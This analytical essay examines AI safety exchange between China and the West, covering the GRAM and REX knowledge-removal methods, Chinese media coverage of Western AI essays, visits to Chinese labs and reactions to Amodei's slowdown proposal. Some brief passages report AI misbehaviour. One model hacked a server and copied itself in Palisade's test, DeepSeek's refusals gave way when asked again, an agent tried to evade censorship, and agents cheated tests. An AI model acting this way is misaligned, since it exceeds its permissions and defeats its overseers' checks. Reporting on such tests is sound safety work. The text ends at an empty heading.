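A compute ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. In a test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the story topics left switched on. Separate models, each trained without the unwanted topics, scored 0.96 but took five times as much training in total. When half the training text had no labels, GRAM removed subjects more thoroughly than filtering did. It scored 0.60 on those subjects, against 0.85 for models trained on filtered text, because filtering misses dangerous text that nobody has labelled.

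Jin and colleagues start with a finished model, which is harder because the dangerous knowledge has already spread. They use mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each piece of text. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, for instance, it chooses 8 out of 256. Their method, REX, works as follows:

1. The researchers count how often the router picks each expert for dangerous text and for general text. In every layer they copy the eight experts with the largest difference between the two frequencies, and weaken the originals.
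2. They continue training. Dangerous text changes only the copies and general text changes only the original experts, while the router learns to send dangerous text to the copies.
3. They cut out the copies and use an existing unlearning method to clean up what is left.
4. They put the copies back for the rest of the model's training, then remove them again before public release. Authorised users can have the complete version.

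On Qwen3.5, removing the copies reduced the score on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 80.8% to 32.4%, where guessing would give 25%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts from another model, Intern-S2, hardly changed its biosecurity score, so the drop wasn't just damage from cutting out parts of the network. The effect also lasted fairly well. After further training on ordinary instructions, Qwen3.5 with REX scored 42.8%, while the best competing method went from 44.1% back up to 78.3%.

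Other results are less favorable. The abstract reports a loss of under 3 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but that figure compares the model with and without the copies. Compared with the original Qwen3.5, the loss was 5.2 points. Intern-S2 recovered to 55% on the biosecurity questions after further training. More importantly, in the main comparison the copies stayed attached during this further training, so they could absorb dangerous knowledge before the researchers removed them. Someone who downloads the public version won't have the copies, so the comparison is better evidence about what a developer can do before release than about what someone else can restore afterwards.

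The talk in July was probably an early account of REX, since the subject and much of the wording match. If so, independent invention explains only part of the overlap between REX and GRAM, because both teams built on gradient routing and took it in different directions. Gradient routing, published in 2024, is a technique for controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. Jin and colleagues cite both it and GRAM. Alex Cloud, who led the 2024 work, is also a co-author of GRAM.

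It is harder to tell whether the Chinese team thought of isolating dangerous knowledge in this way before hearing of GRAM. The team had presumably begun its work before the GRAM paper appeared in July, but the podcast's host had been talking about GRAM for months. He also learned that one large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reports every day on American safety discussions. The October paper cites GRAM, but the citation doesn't show when the team first read about it.

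The Western researchers could now learn something from the Chinese paper. Roland and colleagues did not know how well their separation would survive the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions. Jin and colleagues tested this on models of 26 and 35 billion parameters, while the largest GRAM model had 5 billion. The methods differ, so the result won't transfer directly, but it is still relevant to engineers at Anthropic.

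### Western experiments on Chinese models

Chinese labs supply open models to researchers they have never met. Around 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, are now based on Chinese models, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Safety researchers need a model's weights for any experiment that changes or directly examines them. Anthropic and OpenAI don't let outsiders download their leading models, so the most capable model a Western researcher can use for this work may be Chinese.

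Palisade used a Chinese open-weight model to study self-replication. Its researchers tested whether the model could hack into another server, copy itself there and run the copy, and The Cognitive Revolution's host reports that it could. The experiment would make little sense if the model's weights were inaccessible, because the model has to copy them. Palisade wanted to know what AI systems in general can do, so the model's nationality was largely incidental.

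The British AI Security Institute tested how DeepSeek handles requests for help with hacking. It found that users could get past a refusal by asking again, according to *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. DeepSeek in effect received a free safety test, which it could use without joining an international network or replying to the institute. Outsiders could also check whether asking again still works on its next model.

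Such tests give Western researchers access to a company's model but not to its staff. The researchers can measure how often the model refuses requests, but they can't learn from the weights which safety tests the company ran, what it found or who decided the result was good enough.

### What citations and joint authorship can prove

A citation proves that the authors knew of an earlier work by the time they published. They may have got the idea elsewhere, because researchers often find related papers after starting a project, and reviewers ask them to add more. Researchers may also be influenced by work they don't cite. Use of someone else's data, code or model is firmer evidence of influence. Jin and colleagues could have thought of REX without reading any Western research, but the WMDP scores they reported depended on a Western benchmark.

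Joint authorship is better evidence of contact between people, but it doesn't show how much each person did or where they worked. Duan Yawen of Concordia AI, for example, co-wrote *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, an international survey of the safety features of AI agents. Concordia AI's database requires only a substantial Chinese contribution, so its total can include both joint and entirely Chinese papers, and a higher total doesn't mean more collaboration.

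In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, an international body, released two standards for testing the security of generative AI. Their writers and reviewers came from the Chinese companies Baidu, Tencent, Ant Group and iFlytek, and the Western companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Ant Group employees wrote most of one standard. The other includes five tests for "excessive agency", where a system takes actions with unintended consequences. Some reviewers may only have sent comments, but this is a rare case of staff from both countries' AI companies working on the same safety tests.

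### Do shared topics mean shared priorities?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that it matters. Researchers choose topics for many reasons, including what conferences accept and what their supervisors know. A Tsinghua group could publish ten papers on deception without changing what nearby companies do.

The companies' own records support this objection. The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 Chinese model releases and found that only nine had safety results available at or before launch. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for dangerous capabilities across hacking, biology and loss of control. The companies may have run tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gives no comparable figures for American developers. But if the growth in papers had changed what companies do before a launch, more of these releases would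 probably have come with safety results.

State bodies can also take up a topic before they act on it. In February 2026 the state think tank CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of that list.

Researchers who work on the same problems may feel differently about them. The Cognitive Revolution's host asked a Chinese professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether, over lunch, colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The professor said no, and asked whether Americans really did that. A researcher can study how models deceive people without expecting such a catastrophe, and the resulting paper may be just as useful.

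Shared topics at least make it easier to see what a lab has chosen not to do. The Shanghai AI Laboratory now has a method for removing dangerous knowledge before release and has tried it on its own model Intern-S2. If the lab releases its next large model with the experts that hold dangerous knowledge still inside, it will have done so despite knowing about this method.

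## How Western essays on AI reach Chinese readers

Western writers publish long essays about when very capable AI will arrive and what could go wrong. These are meant for general readers, whereas a method such as REX mainly interests people who might use it. Chinese technology media often summarise the essays within a day or two, without anyone in the West having to arrange it. But many of the essays present China as the opponent, which makes them awkward to publish there.

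### One essay's route into Chinese

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "The Adolescence of Technology" on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends it more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei expects AI to outdo Nobel laureates in most fields, possibly within two years. He sorts the dangers into five groups: AI systems pursuing their own aims, individuals using AI for mass destruction, powerful groups using it to seize control, economic upheaval, and indirect effects. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, says the essay also presents the Chinese Communist Party as an existential threat with a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare".

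AI Era (新智元), an account on the messaging app WeChat, published a Chinese summary the next day. It told readers that humanity was about to gain unimaginable powers and compared them to a sword of Damocles. Duff considers the summary faithful. AI Era also described Amodei favorably, as "gentle and elegant", even though he is a leading advocate of American controls on chip exports to China.

Two days later the financial news service Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) published a nearly complete translation, *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026). It opens with what investors would want to know, such as Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20% annual economic growth and his warning about entry-level office jobs, followed by the translated text. An English version on the trading platform Longport is evidently a machine translation of the Chinese, since it turns the title into "The Puberty of Technology".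 Most of the meaning still survives both translations. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei on a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", which becomes a "tumultuous yet inevitable rite of passage" in the Longport version.

Chinese readers can find the safety arguments in detail. They could learn that Anthropic runs a separate classifier to block help with biological weapons, that this accounts for nearly 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and that Amodei worries competitors will drop such safeguards to save money.

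Amodei lists the actors he worries about "in order of severity", but Duff found that the Chinese translation leaves out the paragraph on the Chinese Communist Party. The translated list therefore opens with democratic countries that are strong in AI, so a Chinese reader could easily conclude that Amodei fears them most.

Duff thought the rest of the essay was intact, but the Longport version shows signs of two more cuts. Amodei refers back to four tools for seizing power, including mass surveillance, but the list has only three and omits surveillance. Later he attacks the arguments for "this sale," though the text has not mentioned a sale. He was presumably writing about selling chips to China. The machine translation into English may have lost these passages, but that seems unlikely because both are so sensitive.

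A surprising amount of sensitive material remains. Amodei still describes Taiwan as a democracy worth defending, puts China several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and compares selling such chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, so a reader could work out which authoritarian state he had in mind.

The liveliest discussion of the essay was on Zhihu (知乎), a question-and-answer site, where threads about it received nearly 280,000 views. Duff quotes one Zhihu user who compared humanity to passengers discussing where to eat while the front of their car has gone over a cliff.

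### Sixty-one Chinese sources

Duff's study is the main evidence on how such essays are received in China. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical who has trained in written Chinese, did the research during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. AI Frontiers published the study in May 2026. He collected 61 sources from mainland China that discussed at least one of four Western essays predicting superintelligent AI within a few years.

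| Essay | Main argument | Chinese articles | Estimated readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | The United States should keep its lead through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
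| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A scenario in which the United States and China race to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei | The main risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state media outlet, covered "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy". Duff found no other coverage by state-affiliated bodies.

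He classified 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay, which leaves about nine that did. He sees this as serious, sympathetic engagement. That may be true of the best articles, but a journalist can summarise a forecast neutrally because it is news, even without believing it.

Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% (about twelve articles) for "AI 2027" and 18% (about four) for Amodei's essay. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large if the articles were independent, but they were not, because Chinese outlets often reprint or copy each other.

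One person collected and classified the articles, so it is unclear how often a second reader would have agreed with him. He also chose four prominent essays, which presumably did better than most Western writing on AI safety. His readership estimates are rough, since someone who opened three articles about "AI 2027" may be counted three times. View counts also don't distinguish an engineer at DeepSeek from a student or an investor, so a million readers may include many lab employees or very few.

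Duff suggests that organisers of Track 1 and Track 2 talks can now spend less time explaining basic risks, at least to participants who follow technology. The Chinese scientists who regularly attend such talks had little need to learn about these risks from AI Era. His advice is more useful for meetings with company engineers or younger researchers, if organisers can get them to come.

### Who chooses what Chinese readers see

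Duff found the best coverage on WeChat accounts that specialise in AI, particularly AI Era and Synced (机器之心). Each has millions of followers, and mainstream sites regularly reprint their articles. Their editors decide which Western essays to cover, which parts to translate and what headline to use, and the original authors have no say.

AI Era's article on "AI 2027" shows how far one editor's choices can spread. It was published on 4 April 2025, less than a day after the original, under a headline that said the doomsday timeline had arrived and humans would become "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a study of nine Chinese items from the first few days, traces the article from WeChat to the financial site Sina Finance, then to The Paper. The original scenario includes a Chinese AI company called DeepCent, Chinese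 spies who steal an American model, and a Chinese AI that betrays its makers. None of the eight entries in AI Era's timeline mentions China, so readers on all three platforms saw a timeline that left out the race between the US and China.

AI Era's article ended with criticism from experts who thought the scenario unscientific, and it noted that Kokotajlo had once put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 70%. It was also one of several Chinese articles that described "AI 2027" as 76 pages long when it has 71, which suggests that their writers were copying from one another.

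Editors seem to favor stories about drama, speed and money. "Situational Awareness" had a second wave of coverage about a year after publication, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund reported high returns. "Superintelligence Strategy", a sober argument about deterrence, got only six articles. A complete Chinese translation of "AI 2027", credited to Google's Gemini 2.5 model, had 105 views at the time of the early study, while a Zhihu thread on the scenario had more than 155,000 views over the same period.

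That thread was also much franker than the news articles. Its users argued about chip controls, open and closed models, and how hard it would be to align advanced AI. Some thought the forecast was close to science fiction, written to influence American policy, but one took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up well. Many objected to China's role as the villain. One asked why former OpenAI people hated China when so many of the company's staff were Chinese immigrants. These readers had evidently found what the editors left out, probably by reading the English original.

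### Why China disappears from the summaries

Fear of censorship is an obvious explanation for cuts to an essay, because an account that relies on WeChat for its audience has good reason to remove a risky paragraph before the platform does. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about Xi Jinping's reference to immortality. The message disappeared from his phone and never reached the colleague. Another user tested the phrase and found that WeChat blocked it automatically.

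There is no sign that the state ordered the cuts. People in China could open the "AI 2027" website without special software, and Duff believes the same is true of all four essays. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* therefore attributes the omissions mainly to self-censorship, though it leaves open whether an editor or official influenced AI Era's timeline. Some writers found ways to include sensitive material. A blogger called Liu Wei, who may not live in China, covered the stolen model and the treacherous Chinese AI but referred to China as "East Big" (东大). Another writer presented the whole scenario as science fiction, which let him include Taiwan. His post got 24 views.

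Duff also thinks self-censorship is the most likely cause, but he adds that Chinese readers may be more interested in new technology than in geopolitics. This would help explain why so few outlets covered "Superintelligence Strategy", though that essay's subject is also more sensitive.

How a writer cuts a text can help separate the two causes. An editor worried about boring people will cut whole topics, including harmless ones. On the video site Bilibili, for example, someone posted 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two "AI 2027" authors. The excerpt lacks the discussion of a race with China, but also a section on whether superintelligence could transform science. The uploader may just have posted the beginning.

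Two Chinese versions of Amodei's essay look self-censored. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities", which makes the essay safer but no shorter or more interesting. Wallstreetcn cut the paragraph on the Party but ran some 20,000 words on subjects from gene synthesis to nuclear deterrence, so its editors are very unlikely to have made the cut to hold readers' attention. Short summaries are harder to judge because they leave out most of the essay anyway.

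The gap between 60% and 18% also fits self-censorship fairly well. A writer can mention that "AI 2027" describes a race without criticising the Party, while Amodei's main point about China is that the Party is dangerous. But the race is also the plot of "AI 2027", so it is hard to leave out of a summary.

The early study suggests watching these patterns for signs of what China's leaders think. If they came to see very advanced AI as a matter of national security, censors might start blocking foreign forecasts, and Chinese media might all begin to tell the same story. Duff saw neither a year later and concluded that the state has no settled line on the subject. Censors care most about anything that could lead to street protests, so they may also have seen little danger in a long forecast in English.

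### From commentary to regulation

Duff thinks Chinese technology commentators may influence policymakers as well as the public. He relies on *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, in which Sheehan (2024) worked backwards from China's finished rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to find out where each part came from.

Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. Events create a need for rules, and the ideology of Xi and the Party affects how officials understand that need. In the third layer, which he calls the "world of ideas", academics, journalists and company researchers argue over proposals. Ministries and Party bodies then write the rules. Proposals often go back and forth between the layers.

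Foreign debates enter mainly through the third layer, because the people in it read them. Those people can affect the final text of a regulation because the officials who write it need help. The Cyberspace Administration of China has much experience controlling online content but less expertise in the technical and legal details of AI, so it may consult over a hundred experts on one regulation and ask some to draft parts of it.

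The deepfake rules are a good example. Sheehan found that almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research. The first to mention them, published by Science and Technology Daily in August 2018, was about an American military research project to detect fake videos. The following February, an internet user known as Face Change Bro put one actress's face on another in a television clip, and the clip spread across the Chinese internet. Beijing Youth Daily's report on the scandal cited a Carnegie Endowment explainer on how countries should respond to deepfakes.

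In May 2020, Tencent's research institute published a report in which it reviewed American and European proposals for regulating deepfakes and warned against overregulation. The institute argued that the word "deepfake" made the technology sound bad and proposed "deep synthesis", a term that had never appeared in Chinese state media. When the Cyberspace Administration published its draft rules in January 2022, it used Tencent's term and a similarly broad definition. The rules therefore covered AI-generated text as well as fake videos, which may have been more than Tencent wanted.

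Foreign research helped Chinese writers describe the problem and compare solutions, but it took a domestic scandal over a face-swap video to make legislators act. Two months after the video, they announced a ban on using technology to fake a person's likeness. Sheehan can't say exactly how Tencent's term got into the draft.

He has better evidence about the origin of a clause that protects delivery workers from the algorithms that set their schedules. Advisers on the regulation told him that the clause came from the outcry over a magazine exposé in 2020. The magazine had drawn on Chinese sociologists who had cited American scholars, so there was some foreign influence on the clause, but it was faint.

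Duff has no comparable evidence for the four essays. He names no adviser who read "AI 2027" and no rule that came out of it, so his claim about policymakers is only a reasonable guess. To test it with Sheehan's method, a researcher could look up when the phrase "operational loss of control", which appears in the May 2026 policy on AI agents, entered the Chinese press and whom the first articles cited.

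The institutions that handled deepfakes still exist. Shi Lin of CAICT led the AIIA committee that worked on deepfakes from 2019, and in September 2023 the alliance chose Shi to lead a new committee on AI *anquan*. A Chinese researcher who wanted to turn an argument from a Western essay into a rule could reasonably start there.

### Translated books

Books take longer to reach Chinese readers than essays such as "AI 2027", which AI Era brought to them in less than a day. CITIC Press, a state-owned publisher in Beijing, published a Chinese edition of *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2015, the year after the original, and one of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2020, again about a year after the English edition. But a book has a few hundred pages to make its argument, so readers get more than the frightening parts.

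It is hard to tell what these translations changed. Logogram notes that a framework for safe AI from Zhou Bowen's Shanghai laboratory resembles Russell's idea that an AI system should remain uncertain about what people want. But Zhou used to work in the United States and could have read Russell in English. Huang Tiejun ended his 2015 article on machine intelligence with his own Classical Chinese translation of a line from Alan Turing. Translated books probably matter more for students, officials and general readers than for senior scientists like Zhou and Huang.

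### Chinese texts in English

Chinese writing on AI safety reaches English readers through newsletters, several of which are produced by one or two people. Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has translated Chinese texts for ChinAI for years. His subscribers vote on what he translates, and he relies on voluntary payments.

In 2026 they chose CAICT's announcement of its new safety tests. The announcement contained few details, so Ding instead translated the think tank's safety report from the previous November. For that report, CAICT assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. It rated two of them high-risk and nine medium-risk, but kept most of the results anonymous. After reading the report, Ding withdrew his newsletter's earlier conclusion that CAICT's safety benchmark had narrowed, because he had missed its detailed tests of coding models.

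Logogram explains what individual Chinese scientists think, often with blunt criticism. It draws mostly on Chinese-language material, including many speeches to purely Chinese audiences that nobody had promoted abroad, so the scientists were probably not talking about risk just to impress foreigners. Their public statements still need careful reading, because prominent people avoid contradicting the Party and sometimes repeat a message they have been told to promote. They can speak more freely on questions the leadership has not settled.

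Logogram features Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo partly because they were among the most vocal on safety, so an English reader can't tell from these three how many of their colleagues agree with them.

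## What Western writers change inside Chinese labs

Someone has to go and ask engineers at a lab like Moonshot to find out whether they have read "AI 2027" and whether it changed anything they do. Several Western writers have done so since 2025, and their accounts are probably the best evidence on the question, though there isn't much of it.

It is easy to read too much into these accounts, because they bear on three different claims:

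- Exposure: people at a lab have come across a Western safety argument.
- Belief: they think the argument is right.
- Action: the lab works differently because of it.

An engineer may know an argument well and still think it is silly. A lab may also adopt a Western safety test because a customer or regulator wants one, even though nobody there has changed their mind.

### The visits

Most of the first-hand accounts come from one trip in spring 2026. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, described it in *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (Interconnects). A British writer then at the China Media Project wrote *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* (Lingua Sinica). White, Kevin Xu of Interconnected and Afra Wang were in the same group. Wang's most relevant piece is the earlier *Topology of "China AI"* (2025), in which she interviewed an anonymous Chinese engineer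 she calls H. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, travelled separately in July 2026.

| Account | Who the writer met | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, 2025 | H, who leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies | A meeting in Shenzhen and a three-hour call, which Wang edited heavily; H withheld his name and employer |
| Interconnects, spring 2026 | Researchers at Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba's Qwen team, Meituan, Xiaomi, 01.ai and others | Group visits; many conversations off the record |
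| Lingua Sinica, spring 2026 | Staff at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud and others | Usually a few people at each company, sometimes in a conference room |
| White, spring 2026 | Researchers, founders and investors, including DeepSeek staff in two cities | Meetings and meals, some with people he already knew |
| The Cognitive Revolution, July 2026 | Professors, company leaders and ordinary residents | No names or employers; Labenz paid his own way, apart from about six meals |

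These visits were short. Lambert stopped at Alibaba's Beijing campus on the way from the airport, then visited five companies and a university in 36 hours. He relied on the roughly 30% of his group who spoke Mandarin. The spring accounts also aren't independent of each other. The Lingua Sinica writer and Xu, possibly talking to the same person, both heard artificial general intelligence (AGI) defined as the point when AI could do the speaker's own job.

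The hosts also wanted something from the trip. The Beijing News covered it and quoted an anonymous source who had met the group. According to Lingua Sinica, the source called the exchange a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad, and hoped that companies such as Apple and Walmart might adopt them. A company would like foreign visitors to report that it takes safety seriously, so such assurances are weak evidence. An engineer who tells the same visitors that safety research is a waste of time is probably sincere.

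The setting seems to have affected the answers too. In a conference room, a respected Chinese policy expert told the group that safety researchers worried about ordinary people being able to advance frontier models. The Lingua Sinica writer asked whether open-source AI was a concern. The expert paused, then said no, saying that it helps the Global South. In private conversations on the same trip, the writer gathered that it would be a problem if a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos fell into the wrong hands.

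Lambert got a similar warning from a reader of Interconnects who claimed to work at one of the labs he had named. Lambert had described Chinese labs as full of respect for one another, and the reader replied that tribalism between them is real and that people may not have wanted to show it to a visitor. Nobody has verified where this reader works, but the caution reasonably applies to any hosted visit.

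### Who has met the arguments

According to White, the researchers he met read X every day for paper announcements and debates about methods. They will sooner or later come across Western arguments about safety there, but White doesn't say which ones they had read.

H follows Western writing more closely than most. He scrolls through X and checks LessWrong before driving to work. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he deleted Zhihu because he thought Chinese social media offered only recycled opinions, and spent many hours on LessWrong instead. There he met Teortaxes, a pseudonymous Russian blogger in Argentina who later became well known for promoting DeepSeek.

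H has almost certainly seen Western safety arguments on LessWrong, but when he spoke to Wang he recalled discussions of what the Transformer (the standard design for language models) really represents, and of OpenAI's video generator Sora. He seems to have gone there for good technical conversation. Wang assumes that countless engineers in China are like him, but she sought him out for a long interview because he was unusually thoughtful and bilingual.

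There is stronger evidence of exposure at the company whose AI agent reports daily on the American safety debate. Labenz and several others heard about the agent from senior staff, including the heads of marketing, communications and AI security and the company's top lawyer. Somebody there clearly wants to know what American safety writers are saying, but the reason is less clear. A communications chief might use the report to prepare for criticism and a lawyer to anticipate regulation, and neither would need to pass it to the people who train the models.

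Chinese researchers may also hear of a Western text without reading it. Labenz asked a professor who has published a great deal on AI safety whether he and his colleagues read "AI 2027". The professor said not really, because it was "too political". Labenz took him to mean the story's conflict between the United States and China. A professor's answer isn't evidence about company staff. But if even a safety specialist avoids the scenario for this reason, its plot about a race may have put off some of its most receptive Chinese readers.

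### What they make of the arguments

According to Lambert, far fewer researchers at Chinese labs than in America had sophisticated views on the long-term risks of AI or wanted to influence them. He wrote that his questions "hang in the air with a simple confusion", as if he had made a category error. One researcher answered by citing the idea that engineers run China while lawyers run the United States. The researchers saw their job as building the best model.

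Lambert first attributed this reluctance to extreme humility, saying the researchers didn't want to comment on subjects they weren't informed about. On 7 May he published a correction, saying that humility could play a part but that the researchers had also grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change. The correction weakens the case that they have no views, because a researcher who has learned not to discuss such matters might be quite worried about advanced AI and still say nothing about it to an American writer.

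The reader who claimed to work at a lab wrote that building superintelligence takes people "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence", but that an engineering mindset often overwhelms social and moral perspectives, as does power. If that claim is true, at least one lab employee shares a central Western concern and feels outnumbered. A related complaint in the Interconnects comments is that many Chinese scholars debate the ethics of AI, but rarely with the people who build it.

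Moonshot's technicians were much blunter, telling the Lingua Sinica writer's group that AI safety research was "overrated". They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence in their own models when the company was so short of computing power. One worried more about jobs than about human extinction. They had heard the argument and rejected it, at least as it applied to them. But a model doesn't have to be superintelligent to help someone break into a computer system, and Moonshot has since begun to restrict the use of Kimi for that purpose.

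Several people gave Labenz another counterargument, that a model with trillions of parameters needs serious hardware, so a disturbed individual can't simply run one on a laptop. He also suspects that some start-ups are reassured by being behind. By the time they match an American model's abilities, comparable models have been in public use for months, and if nothing terrible has happened, it probably won't. This reasoning is sensible for models that trail the American ones, but it fails if a Chinese lab catches up or if American labs start having serious accidents. Labenz also heard that some people in China regard AI safety as a Western psychological operation to slow the country down, though he met nobody who seemed to think so.

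The more dramatic Western essays face another obstacle in China. They predict superintelligence fairly soon, but H agrees with Wang that few people in Chinese AI really expect that. Wang suspects that many founders talk about AGI for prestige and government subsidies. Someone who thinks AGI is a slogan has no particular reason to worry about losing control of it. Still, some practitioners presumably do worry now, since H mentions in passing that in 2022 and 2023 they had not yet developed "today's 'AI doom anxiety'".

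### What the labs' leaders have said

H can think of perhaps one Chinese entrepreneur who is genuinely committed to AGI: Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. According to H, who is interpreting Liang rather than quoting him, Liang is certain that AGI must be "sparse", using only a small part of its network at a time, much as the brain runs on very little energy. This view is about how to build AGI, not whether it would be dangerous. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, though according to Lingua Sinica it has acknowledged the common Western argument that individual bad actors could exploit weaknesses in open-weight models.

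Z.ai's leaders have come closest to endorsing the Western case in public. They signed the Beijing and Venice statements, and Tang Jie promised money for interpretability. In doing so, people with authority over a frontier lab expressed their beliefs, though they also gained good publicity. The signatures came out of meetings with scientists, so essays may have had little to do with them.

Alibaba's Qwen team reached its pessimistic view of reward hacking through its own technical work rather than from Western writers, since engineers can see for themselves when an agent cheats on a test.

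### Borrowing from METR

The best evidence that Chinese labs act on Western safety work is a remark by a developer who trains agents at one of the companies the Lingua Sinica writer's group visited on the spring trip. The developer told the group that the main difficulty was preventing the agent from hacking websites, and that the team had drawn on METR's work to write its own internal safety framework.

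Nobody outside the company has seen that framework, and the developer didn't say which of METR's ideas went into it. Even so, a Chinese company used Western safety work to decide how to handle its own systems. The team drew on METR's published work after its agents misbehaved and it needed a way to restrain them. It had been working on the problem for months before the Cyberspace Administration of China issued its guidance on agents, so it wasn't simply obeying the regulator.

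The Lingua Sinica writer saw such trouble while testing Tencent's version of the OpenClaw agent in WeChat. The agent tried to get around China's internet censorship to look for information. This is probably one of the few failures that would alarm both METR and a Chinese censor.

Several researchers said they concentrate on the immediate problems of current models. Such a team can use a test that checks whether agents exceed their permissions, but it is harder to see how a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 would change its daily work, even if everyone on the team found the forecast convincing.

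### The answer to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he argued that leading labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models. The essay was an unusually good test of Western writers' influence because he called for a specific action. He warned that unless researchers slowed down, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

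But Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", according to *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (The Korea Times, 2026). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He did say that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. A researcher at DeepSeek could accept everything Amodei said about the risks and still notice that his plan was meant to keep DeepSeek behind.

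State media replied first, with a Global Times editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI within a day. China Daily followed on 14 September with an editorial comparing the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China.

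The most detailed attack was Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the leading companies were trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. He also thought the timing suited Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, because the company could present weaker growth as responsible behaviour. The newspaper supported its case with American sources, including The Wall Street Journal and David Sacks, a former White House AI official who called the plan regulatory capture. So the Western writers who influenced the Chinese reaction included people who disagreed with Amodei.

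Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun objected to what Amodei had said about China, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The remarks that news agencies quoted do not show whether Guo thought AI might escape human control.

Other officials had already accepted part of the warning. In the new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released the same day as Guo's reply, the drafters described a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and warned that development might exceed human anticipation and control. Amodei's warning of the same danger came only two days earlier, too late to have influenced the framework, so the idea had evidently reached the drafters earlier by another route.

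Similar caution applies to an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in a magazine overseen by the internet regulator. Chen accused certain countries of using national security as an excuse to restrict others' access to technology. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, which relays a Washington Post report, treats this as a response to the slowdown plan. But the magazine published Chen's essay the day after Amodei's, so Chen had probably finished writing it before Amodei's came out.

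Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the advisory firm Trivium, said on the Trivium China Podcast that she thinks China takes the risks of AI seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Her interpretation fits all this fairly well. Even the China Daily editorial ended by asking for cooperation where neither country could manage the consequences alone.

An engineer who had worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models rejected the proposed slowdown because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, which relays a report by Nikkei Asia. He is one employee and wasn't announcing company policy, but his reply shows that he knew about the proposal. As reported, he objected to who would control the technology. He may also have thought the danger was exaggerated, which would be a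 separate disagreement.

Chinese developers may have little appetite for pacing, as NDTV Profit infers from the 16 models they released in a single month, but those releases are poor evidence for it. Developers must have largely finished many of the models before Amodei published anything, and White counted five major releases in one week in April. The labs had little reason to slow down in any case. President Trump had rejected the plan within two days, so a Chinese company that followed Amodei's advice would have had no assurance that its American competitors had to do the same.

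### Claude on the engineers' screens

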